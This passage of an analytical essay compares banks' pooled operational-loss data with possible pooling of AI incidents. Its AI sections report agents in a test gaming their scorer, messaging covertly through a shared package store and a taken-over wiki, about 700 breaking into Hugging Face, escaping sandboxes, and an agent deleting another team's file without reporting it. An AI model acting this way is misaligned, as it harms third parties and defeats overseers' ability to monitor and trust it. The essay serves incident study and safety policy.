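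If the delays for external fraud and improper practices followed exponential curves with the averages in the table, banks would have recognised about 54% of a year's external frauds by the end of that year, but only 19% of its improper practices. The data would therefore be missing most of the year's losses from improper practices, the costliest event type. Counting losses by date of recognition only partly helps, because a bank may add the cost of a settlement years later under the original date.

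The simplest solution is to ignore the latest data. The researchers had records up to early 2019 but dropped everything after 2017. Carrivick and Cope instead adjusted ORX data with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. In the simplest version, the analyst uses older losses to estimate what share of losses banks recognise within a given time, then divides the recent count by that share. If banks have recorded 19 improper practices and the share is 19%, the estimated total is 100.

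This correction is least precise when most losses are still unrecorded. Two more recorded losses would raise the estimate from 100 to about 111. If banks now discover losses faster, the old share is too low and the estimate is too high. The correction also doesn't estimate the size of the missing losses, which may be larger than usual if expensive lawsuits take longer to settle.

The delays also matter for bankers' pay, because a manager whose staff mis-sell a product could collect two annual bonuses before the bank recognises the cost. This is an argument for deferring part of a bonus for years.

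### Easy money, supervision and cyber losses

The same researchers compared losses in each region, as a share of banks' income, with earlier economic conditions. They measured interest rates against a standard formula based on inflation and economic output. When rates were one standard deviation lower than usual by this measure, losses were 16% higher over the next year and 21% higher over the next two. A one-standard-deviation rise in credit relative to its long-run trend preceded increases of 8% and 9% over the same periods. One explanation is that banks take more risks and relax their controls in good times, and discover the consequences later.

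The credit result is statistically weaker, and the abstract of the 2023 journal version of *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* omits it. In both cases, losses became more numerous but not clearly larger, the opposite of what happened in the financial crisis. The regressions remove changes that affected every region at once, probably including much of the crisis, so they may describe ordinary upswings better than the disasters that banks most want to predict.

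The researchers measured supervision with an index from 0 to 1 that reflects, for example, whether a country's supervisor is independent and inspects banks effectively. Their regression implies that losses were about 40% lower a year after a region's score rose by 0.1. The paper's text gives a reduction of 67%, but the same coefficient implies roughly a 67% increase in losses when the score falls by 0.1. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% range from about 3% to 64%, because it rests on only 130 yearly observations of a few regions. Banks also discovered losses sooner where supervision was stronger. Faster discovery should increase recorded losses at first, so it probably doesn't explain the lower losses.

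The ORX data had no category for cyber losses, so the researchers used event types to build a narrow and a broad definition. The narrow one covers technology failures and damage to computer systems, and includes almost 14,000 events, about 2% of the records. The broad one adds theft, fraud and unauthorised trading, many of which have little to do with computers. Cyber losses made up a small share of total losses, though they rose sharply in 2016, mainly at small and medium-sized banks.

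Cyber losses could still account for up to a third of the estimated 99.9th percentile annual loss under the loss distribution approach, which put the cyber total as high as 4.2% of banks' gross income. With the analytical method, the highest estimate was 0.65%, or about a ninth of the total for all operational losses. The claim that cyber risk dominates the tail therefore depends heavily on the method, and probably on the broad definition.

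Under the narrow definition, technology failures caused most of the losses by value, and hacking appeared to cause little damage. The EU's incident reports for 2025 have a similar pattern. System failures made up 51% of major incidents, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*.

### Do banks that invest in AI lose more?

The Federal Reserve's loss records identify each bank, so researchers can look for causes that they couldn't find in ORX's anonymous records. For example, *Operational Risk is More Systemic than You Think* (Berger, Curti and colleagues, 2020) used supervisory data on large US banks from 2002 to 2016 and found that operational losses threaten the stability of the financial system, partly by reducing the market value of the banks that suffer them.

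*AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) combines the Federal Reserve's loss records with data on banks' AI staff. Its sample contains 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 at 36 large banking groups between 2010 and 2018. These groups held about 82% of US banking assets at the end of the period.

They measured AI investment by the share of a bank's employees with AI skills. Other researchers had built this measure by searching job advertisements for skills that often appear alongside terms such as "machine learning", then looking for those skills in employees' online résumés. McLemore and Mihov compared each bank's quarterly losses, relative to its assets, with its AI share in the previous year. They allowed for differences in size, growth, profitability, patents and several other characteristics.

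A bank whose AI share was one standard deviation higher had 24% higher losses. For the median bank, with $174 billion in assets, this comes to about $12 million a quarter.

McLemore and Mihov attribute the increase mainly to external fraud, problems with clients and products, and system failures. External fraud accounts for about 25% of the estimated increase and problems with clients and products for about 35%, but system failures account for only about 1%, and that result is statistically weak. Most of the rest comes from internal fraud and errors in processing transactions, but those estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

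Banks with a larger share of AI staff also had more very large losses. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 30% more losses in the top 1% by size relative to the bank's assets. These losses account for more than four-fifths of the estimated increase in money lost, so the main result depends on a fairly small number of events.

Banks that hire AI specialists may differ in other ways that lead to losses. Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2024) found that banks with more financial innovation before or during the 2008 crisis, measured by patents, had more severe losses during the crisis. The losses might therefore come from quickly adopting any new technology, not just AI. The AI study controls for patents, but they are an imperfect measure of innovation.

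McLemore and Mihov tested the causal link in several ways. When they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between banks, the effect fell from 24% to about 16%. They also looked at banks that had long recruited science and engineering graduates from universities with strong AI research. These banks could hire AI specialists more easily once commercial demand took off, for reasons that should have little to do with their losses. When McLemore and Mihov used only the differences in AI investment that came from this hiring advantage, the estimated effect was about 49%, roughly double the original 24%. The ordinary estimate may be too low because the résumé data measure AI investment poorly. The larger estimate may also reflect riskier business at banks that recruit from those universities.

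The timing of losses gives some further support. Losses rose about a year after a bank increased its AI share and the effect then faded, as expected if banks struggled at first to connect new tools to old systems. Future increases in AI staff were not significantly associated with current losses, but the estimate for increases in the coming year was almost half the size of the main effect, and data on 36 banks are not precise enough to dismiss it. McLemore and Mihov therefore go too far in concluding that the lack of a significant association rules out losses causing banks to hire AI staff.

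AI might also help banks find and record losses they would otherwise have missed. The test based on universities can't rule this out, because better detection would be an effect of hiring AI staff. Better detection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since banks rarely overlook their largest losses. The study is good evidence that adopting AI caused some losses, but weak evidence about how many.

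The results cover machine learning from 2010 to 2018, before banks began using large language models. *Artificial Intelligence and Risk-Taking in Banking* (Drăgan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that banks that used AI more intensively were less stable the following year, mainly because their earnings were lower and more volatile. But McLemore and Mihov cite one study in which AI made firms' earnings less volatile and another in which it reduced banks' bad loans. AI could plausibly improve lending decisions while creating new ways for a bank's operations to fail.

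### Comparing peers and checking scenarios

Most banks that use pooled data ask simpler questions, such as whether they lose more than similar banks. To find out, a bank divides its losses by a measure of its size. In the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise, the typical bank had 0.82 losses of €20,000 or more a year for each billion euros of assets, and the middle half of banks had between 0.36 and 1.66. A bank with €100 billion in assets and 200 such losses a year has a rate of 2.0, higher than at least three-quarters of the banks in the exercise.

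An unusually high rate of losses does not prove that a bank's controls are poor. Banks using the advanced measurement approach had two to three times as many losses of €1 million or more, relative to their size, as other banks. The Committee thought this might be partly because these banks were larger and more complex, and partly because they kept better records. A bank with an unusually high rate should therefore check which types of loss are responsible before spending money on new controls.

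Totals can also hide a change in a particular risk. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) reports that the severity of technology failures nearly tripled, and a bank that looked only at the total might cut its technology budget at the wrong time. But a single event could cause an increase that large. If 100 failures cost €300,000 each, one more costing €60 million would nearly triple the average. Members can check the individual records to see whether failures have generally become more expensive.

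Pooled losses also help banks write scenarios. Managers can start with a loss at another bank, ask whether it could happen at their own, and estimate how often it might occur and what it would cost. They can compare their estimates with those of other banks. In the 2008 exercise, estimates for unauthorised trading ranged from €1 million to €1.2 billion. The largest scenario of any kind was €101.2 billion, more than the total actual losses the 119 banks had reported.

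When the Committee compared frequencies, the typical bank's scenarios implied a little over twice as many losses above €10 million as its records did. Many banks had twenty scenarios for every actual loss of that size, but this ratio doesn't show how much managers exaggerated the risk, because it ignores how often they expected each scenario to happen. Twenty scenarios that each happen once a century imply only one loss every five years.

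As with capital models, pooled data provide a better test of such scenarios than a single bank's data. If 80 banks each expect one large loss every five years, together they should record about 160 in a decade. If they record only 65, most of the scenarios are too pessimistic, the industry has had an unusually good decade, or many losses are missing from the pool.

### Has pooling reduced losses?

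Pooling could reduce losses if banks use the data to find and fix their weaknesses. ORX suggests that greater awareness, better risk management and digital processes have helped prevent the most severe losses. Its banks reported 19% fewer losses in 2024 than in 2019, and the total amount lost was much lower. But ORX adds that part of the fall in numbers may be due to the nature of the events and its reporting requirements. Some losses from recent years have probably not reached the pool yet.

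Not all types of loss have become less common. ORX's banks recorded 34,445 external frauds in 2024, down from a peak of 39,651 in 2022 but still high. Banks discover fraud fairly quickly, so with this many cases a pool should have plenty of recent data on it. The high count does not show that pooling failed, because there might have been even more fraud without it.

Falling totals can't show whether pooling reduced losses, because other things changed at the same time. There were fewer fines for misconduct from before the financial crisis, regulators tightened their rules, and banks replaced manual work with software. ORX was also gaining members while losses rose towards their peak in 2011, but that doesn't show that pooling caused the rise.

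There is better evidence that banks can reduce their losses by changing how they operate. Curti, Fauver and Mihov (2023), in *Workforce Policies and Operational Risk*, found that US banks with socially responsible workforce policies lost less relative to their assets and had fewer severe losses. However, they used supervisory data, and ORX's members could not have discovered this from their anonymous records.

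A convincing test of pooling would compare the change in losses at banks that joined a pool with the change at similar banks that stayed out. The Federal Reserve could try this, since it has loss records from large US banks whether or not they belong to ORX. It would have to account for banks that joined just after a very bad year, because their losses would probably have fallen anyway.

Even then, heavy tails would make a modest benefit very hard to detect. In McLemore and Mihov's data, the standard deviation of quarterly losses relative to assets is about twice the average. Suppose joining a pool reduces losses by 10%. If each quarter's losses were independent, researchers would need about 7,100 quarterly observations from members and as many from non-members for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 18 banks in each group, that would take almost a century. A study of the number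 of losses could take much less time, because the number varies less than the total cost, but it might miss any effect on the rare disasters that banks created the pools to understand.

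## Could AI developers pool their incidents in the same way?

AI developers could copy much of the banks' arrangement, but they would probably gain less from it. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so anonymity would be weak, and no capital rule gives them a reason to want one another's data. They also replace their models every few months, so old records are a poor guide to new systems. A pool could still warn developers about new kinds of failure, which takes far fewer records than estimating how often disasters happen.

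### What developers and the public share now

Most public records of AI incidents come from the news. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects media reports of harm or near harm involving AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026, which took its numbering to 1,618. The largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence operations, with 25. Only 11 entries were in the group for cybersecurity and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

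Atherton, the database's lead editor, warns against treating these numbers as a measure of how often harm occurs. The batch contains many entries from Kosovo, for instance, because Atherton looked closely at local coverage of an election there and then worked back through older stories.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to search the news and held about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, but the software applies the term loosely and includes, for example, a speech in which SoftBank's chief executive warned about the dangers of AI. The monitor also counts some events more than once. A leak of data on 146 home-loan agents at Hyundai Capital has its own entry and is also part of an entry on a wave of attacks on South Korean banks.

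Like the news databases that banks use, these collections miss whatever companies don't disclose. They also contain little technical detail. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and the 4,743 reports about them. The database's editors have tried to fill the gaps by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one.

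Developers share some information privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that the members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to them, and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Members can use the shared information only for safety and security. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

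This is closer to a warning service than to a loss pool. A member can learn that a jailbreak exists and block it. But the agreement's three categories do not include incident counts or usage figures for each model, so a member could not use them to calculate how often incidents occur.

The closest thing to ORX is an exchange that the American research organisation MITRE launched in October 2024. According to MITRE (2024), anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system, and MITRE then considers their organisation for membership of a group that receives the anonymised records. This comes close to the reciprocity that ORX relies on. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) adapts a standard cybersecurity format to record the affected system, its users, the attacker and how the incident was detected. Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered worked on the wider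 project, but Microsoft was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum among the listed collaborators.

Researchers at METR, which tests AI systems independently, have also assembled a small collection that covers several leading developers. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

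The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also require developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, but not to one another.

### Proposals for something larger

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a hybrid scheme. Companies would have to report certain incidents to an independent body, people could report others voluntarily, and journalists and the public could add what they found. A separate agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

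*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, by Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, proposes a global database of AI failures in financial markets. Only regulators would contribute, since firms already report such failures to them in confidence. The records would leave out dates and give percentages instead of absolute figures, to make firms harder to recognise. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on 2,999 synthetic incidents, so they have yet to show that it would hide the identity of a firm in a real incident.

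CSET's proposal draws lessons from healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Gupta and colleagues look to healthcare and aviation, even though they are writing about finance. Neither proposal takes banks' loss pools as its main model. Aviation is a good model for finding out why a particular accident happened, but banks built their pools to estimate how often losses happen and how large they can get, and that use is harder to transfer to AI.

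### How bad was it?

Banks can compare a flood with a fraud because both cost money. Some AI incidents also cause financial losses. In one entry in the AI Incident Database, someone used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. But other entries from the same three months involve a driverless taxi that blocked an ambulance and students who made pornographic images of their classmates. A pool could record money, injuries and leaked personal data separately, but to combine them into one total, it would have to assign a dollar value to injuries and leaked data.

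METR grades each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and by how much it did to avoid detection, regardless of the harm it caused. Each scale has four tiers, based on the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from an agent that stays within the bounds of its task to one that resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

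This makes it possible to grade an incident in which nobody was hurt. But the tiers are only ranks, so nobody can say whether an incident in the top tier is ten or a thousand times as bad as one in the second. An analyst therefore cannot calculate average severity or fit a generalised Pareto curve, and could at most use a pool to estimate how often incidents in each tier occur. The pool would also need a grader that every member trusted. METR uses one of Anthropic's models to place incidents within the tiers, and 21 of the 44 incidents come from Anthropic's own publications.

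An AI pool should include near misses, which ORX largely leaves out. If agents escape a secure test environment and happen to do no damage, the developer loses nothing, but others would want to know. But the number of near misses found depends on how hard someone looks. In its tests of developers' models, METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and listed only those it thought most interesting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to detect cheating and treats its results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases.

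Suppose two developers each have 100 near misses in a year. One reviews all its agents' work and reports 100. The other reviews a random 5% and reports about five, so the more careful developer looks 20 times as dangerous. Banks that kept better records had the same problem, but a bank's accountants will eventually notice most missing money, whereas a near miss creates no discrepancy in the accounts for anyone to find.

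The Frontier Model Forum suggests formal reports for serious incidents and voluntary sharing for near misses. That seems sensible because members could then use near misses as warnings without comparing one another's totals.

### One incident or 700?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, which required them to attack software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

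Many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked.

ORX's root-event rule groups all losses that would not have happened without the same first event, so the break-in would be one record. A pool that counted every agent that took part would have about 700 records.

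Whether the incident is recorded as 700 events or one greatly affects how precise the estimated rate appears. With 700 independent events, the standard error would be only about 4% of the rate. If a developer has one event in a month, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about one every three years to more than five a month. One record is the better choice, because the agents recruited one another and were not independent. The record could give the number of agents as a measure of the incident's size, just as a bank's record gives the amount lost.

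The rule also needs a limit on how far back to look for a shared cause. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. If the same flaw in training led to all of them, someone could argue for a single record. By that logic, almost everything a model ever did wrong would count as one event. ORX treats unrelated mistakes by the same clerk as separate events, and an AI pool could treat a model's unrelated failures the same way.

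A pool would also have to decide who reports. OpenAI and Hugging Face could each submit a record of the break-in, as European banks do when a shared supplier fails. If companies that use AI joined the pool alongside developers, one faulty model could produce hundreds of reports. Giving linked records a shared code would help, but it would also show members which reports involved the same model.

### Incidents per what?

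A developer with more customers will usually have more incidents, so members would need an exposure indicator. Banks use gross income. For AI developers, the obvious candidates are the number of users, the number of hours that agents work, and the number of model calls, meaning individual requests to a model. The choice can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
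|---|---|---|
| Incidents in a year | 20 | 10 |
| Users | 200 million | 20 million |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 20 million |
| Incidents per million users | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 2 | 0.5 |

Developer B looks five times as dangerous as developer A per user, but A looks four times as dangerous as B per agent-hour. If the incidents all involve agents, agent-hours are the better measure. For incidents in which chatbots encourage self-harm, users or conversations would be more relevant. The pool could use a different measure for each type of incident, much as ORX collects income separately for each business line.

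Even agent-hours aren't comparable over time, because if a new model works twice as fast, its agents do twice as much in an hour and have twice as many chances to fail. Counting model calls avoids this problem, but an agent may need thousands of calls for a task that a chatbot user would finish in one.

Developers may also refuse to share these figures, because they would reveal how much business each company does and how efficiently it runs its models. To protect intellectual property, OpenAI had METR's report leave out some quantitative details about the agents' transcripts. The members could use secure computation to add up their agent-hours without showing them to anyone. That would give a rate for the whole pool, but not for each developer.

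### Hiding among six companies

ORX adds new members' past losses only in batches from at least four banks. In a pool of dozens of banks, this makes it somewhat harder to tell which newcomer a loss came from. If the six members of the Frontier Model Forum started a pool under the same rule, they could all enter in one batch, but a seventh company would have to wait until three others were ready to join.

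Each of the six would still know that any record not its own came from one of five competitors. A few details would often narrow this down. For example, only some developers release models that anyone can download, or sell robots or driverless cars. A record of an agent misusing a particular company's internal software would identify that company.

For example, companies shared two incidents anonymously with METR, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names the four participants in that exercise as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Without knowing anything about an incident, an outsider has a one-in-four chance of guessing which company had it, and another participant, which can rule itself out, has a one-in-three chance.

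Removing dates, as Gupta and colleagues propose for finance, would make AI incident records less useful. Readers need the date to tell which generation of models an incident involved and judge whether it still matters. Removing dates also would not hide the largest incidents. Anyone who read that 700 agents had attacked another company would recognise the incident even without a date.

A larger pool would make its members harder to identify. Thousands of businesses use AI agents, so a hospital or an airline could report an incident anonymously, as a bank does in ORX. But its report would be much less useful without the name of the model that failed, and naming the model would expose the developer, which might not even belong to the pool. MITRE's exchange, which drew interest from both banks and technology companies, may therefore protect the companies that use AI better than the ones that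 build it.

If anonymity cannot work, developers would have to rely on rules about who can see the data and how they can use it. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already limits what members can do with shared information. This promise between named companies could work as long as each has something to lose by breaking it.

### Why would a developer be candid?

AI developers are under no requirement like Basel II's for external data. They might join a shared database to learn from one another, or because a disaster at one company could bring regulation and public anger on all of them.

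But developers would also have to weigh the legal risk. Suppose a developer reports in March that its agents can escape from a test environment, and in July they escape and damage another company's systems. The March report would help anyone trying to prove that the developer knew about the danger and did too little. A bank's records create a similar risk, but a bank usually reports a loss after the damage is done. An AI pool would most need reports of near misses, which are warnings that come before any damage.

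The Frontier Model Forum thinks that information sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Its members would benefit from legal protection, but companies' behaviour suggests that the fear is real. METR let the four developers in its exercise withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. It also let them redact or anonymise private information, and tried not to invite comparisons between the developers.

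Developers sometimes stay silent about serious incidents. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI apparently knew about this for many months before it became public in September 2026.

A company that publishes more about its incidents can also look worse than one that publishes less. In METR's list, 21 of the 24 incidents from public documents come from Anthropic's reports on its models, and the other three come from OpenAI. Anthropic may have more entries because it described more incidents in enough detail for METR to include them, not because its agents misbehaved more often.

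A small pool does give its members more reason to report honestly. Kiss and Homolya assumed that one cheat can destroy a pool, which is doubtful for 80 banks but more realistic for six developers. If one of the six hid the only severe incident of the year, the pool would lose its most important record, and the others might well leave if they found out. They would be more likely to find out if the incident had an outside victim, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

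### A million runs without a disaster

Suppose a developer's agents have completed a million runs, each a separate task, without a severe incident. The developer cannot conclude that the rate is zero. If each run has a probability p of causing a severe incident, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%. Then np equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

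p < 3/n with 95% confidence.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With a million runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per million. If its agents complete 100 million runs a year, that still allows for up to 300 severe incidents.

Five developers with a million clean runs each have five million in total. If their systems are alike and fail independently, the upper limit on the incident rate falls to 0.6 per million runs, or 60 incidents in 100 million. Banks gain from pooling in the same way. If one developer had hidden an incident, the correct limit would be about 0.95 per million.

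The calculation covers only the frequency of incidents. If no developer has had a severe incident, a pool would contain no data for fitting a severity curve.

The gain in frequency also depends on the developers' failures being independent, and there is evidence that they share weaknesses. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models from the same two developers, and all five took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

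If developers share a flaw, their records may all be clean for the same reason, perhaps that nobody has yet given an agent the kind of task that triggers it. Suppose half of each developer's runs test the same conditions as the other developers' runs, so that matching runs either all fail or all succeed. The five million runs then contain only three million distinct tests, half a million shared and half a million from each developer, and the limit rises from 0.6 to 1 per million. If all the runs overlap, the limit returns to 3 per million, the same as for one developer alone.

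A developer's own runs may not be independent either. Before the attack on Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI had launched in parallel persuaded one another to take part. Suppose a developer completes a million runs, in 20 batches of 50,000 agents, without a severe incident. If such an incident happens when the agents in a batch start to cooperate, the developer has effectively seen only 20 clean trials, which is compatible with an incident in up to 14% of batches. Five developers with 100 clean batches between them could lower that limit to about 3%, which would still be alarming.

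New models cause another problem, because one model's clean record may be weak evidence about its successor. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish its tests of AI models. The tracker lists five models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November. Suppose each developer spreads its million runs evenly over a year and replaces its model every three months. Each model then gets 250,000 runs, and the developer's limit is 12 per million. Pooling five developers' current models lowers the limit to 2.4 per million, barely better than the 3 per million that one developer could reach with a model that lasted the year.

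### When the systems are not alike

The limit of 0.6 per million applies to the average of the five developers. If four of them had a rate of zero and the fifth had a rate of 3 per million, the pool would still have a 5% chance of recording no incidents. The limit for any one developer is therefore 3 per million, the same as it could have calculated from its own million runs. To claim the lower figure, a developer has to assume that its system is like the others.

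Gray Swan's results make that a poor assumption. Its reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

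The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the same company also differed widely, as Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

Suppose that severe incidents occur in proportion to cheating in tests, though nobody has shown this and cheating in a test is not itself a severe incident. Suppose also that each of five pool members has run one of the models below a million times without a severe incident. The rule of three then limits the sum of the five severe-incident rates to 3 per million. The last column divides that total among the models in proportion to their cheating rates.

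| Model | Share of test runs with cheating | Limit on severe incidents per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 2.06 |

The pooled figure of 0.6 is about right for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, but it is more than 20 times too high for GPT-6.2 Astra and less than a third of the proper limit for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that chose the most dangerous of these models because the pool's average looked safe would repeat the mistake of a bank that fitted one curve to safe and risky banks together.

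A pool could use test results to adjust for such differences, much as banks scale losses by income. Someone would first have to check that models that cheat more in tests also cause more severe incidents, which would require data on a fair number of severe incidents.

### What a pool could still do

Unlike a bank investigating a trader such as Nick Leeson, an AI developer can rerun an incident by giving an agent the same task in the same environment as often as it likes. If pool records included enough detail to rebuild the situation, each member could test its own models in it.

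This would deal with much of the problem of new models. An incident from an old model is weak evidence about how often its successor will fail, but it is still a good test. If a new model runs through the scenario 10,000 times without failing, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate in that scenario is below 3 in 10,000. Members would have to keep the scenarios out of their training data, as Gray Swan does with its own tests, or a model might learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

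The pool would need only a few records to warn developers. One account of agents exchanging messages through a shared store of software would have been enough for other developers to check whether their agents could do the same. OpenAI could have given a similar warning by telling others sooner about the wiki its agents took over. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its exchange has already led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, though it gives no figures and is describing its own programme.

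A pool would also force its members to agree on definitions. Organisations that study cheating currently define it differently. AISI counts an action if it goes outside the scope of the test or breaks an explicit rule. METR counts actions that are clearly against the user's intention, even if no written rule forbids them. The agent that deleted another team's file might have broken no explicit rule, even though nobody would have wanted the file deleted. Developers could adopt a common definition without exchanging any records, but banks' experience with the root-event rule suggests that people discover where a definition is unclear only when they apply it to real cases.

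Insurers would have a more direct use for counts. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies that use AI agents, and none has a severe incident in a year. By the rule of three, the yearly rate could still be as high as 3% per company. If an incident costs $50 million, the insurer might have to charge each company up to $1.5 million a year just to cover expected losses. If ten such insurers pooled their records, the upper bound on the rate would fall to about 0.3%, and the premium could fall to $150,000.

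That reduction depends on the incidents being independent. If all 100 companies use the same model and it fails everywhere in the same week, the insurer owes $5 billion. A pool that recorded which model each customer used could at least show insurers how much of their business depended on one developer.

### A compulsory collector or open reports

A government body could require every developer to report, including those that would never join a pool. It would know which company had each incident, so it could look for causes, as McLemore and Mihov did when they linked banks' losses to their AI staff. According to CSET, voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. This is a strong argument for mandatory reporting in AI, where a single unreported incident could be the only severe one that year.

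A regulator could also check the incident reports it receives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Few companies would give competitors that much access, even if a pool's rules required it.

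The Frontier Model Forum warns that compulsory reporting can go wrong in three ways. If the definition of an incident is too broad, trivial reports may bury the serious ones. If deadlines are too short, companies will report before they understand what happened. And if sharing something with competitors triggers a duty to tell the government, companies will share less. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, but the last warning is hard to dismiss. A law could reduce that problem by keeping what companies share about near misses out of lawsuits, while still requiring them to report actual harm.

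Another weakness of compulsory schemes is easier to fix. The Federal Reserve does not show banks each other's reports, but an AI regulator could send each developer the others' reports with sensitive details removed. This would provide the main benefit of a pool without relying on developers to volunteer.

Open reports would avoid the problem of anonymity. When severe incidents are this rare, a detailed account of one may be more useful than a database. A developer that reads METR's report on the break-in can learn how the agents found one another, why they wanted to cheat and how they divided up the work. A coded record like those in ORX would contain almost none of this. A company would have to withhold details that could help attackers exploit an unfixed weakness, but it could publish them after fixing it.

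Openness is hard to sustain if it depends on a company's goodwill. OpenAI invited the investigators in, set the period they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its fear of discouraging other companies from allowing such investigations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An agency like the one CSET proposes would have a legal right to the evidence, so it would not need to worry about whether the next company would invite it.
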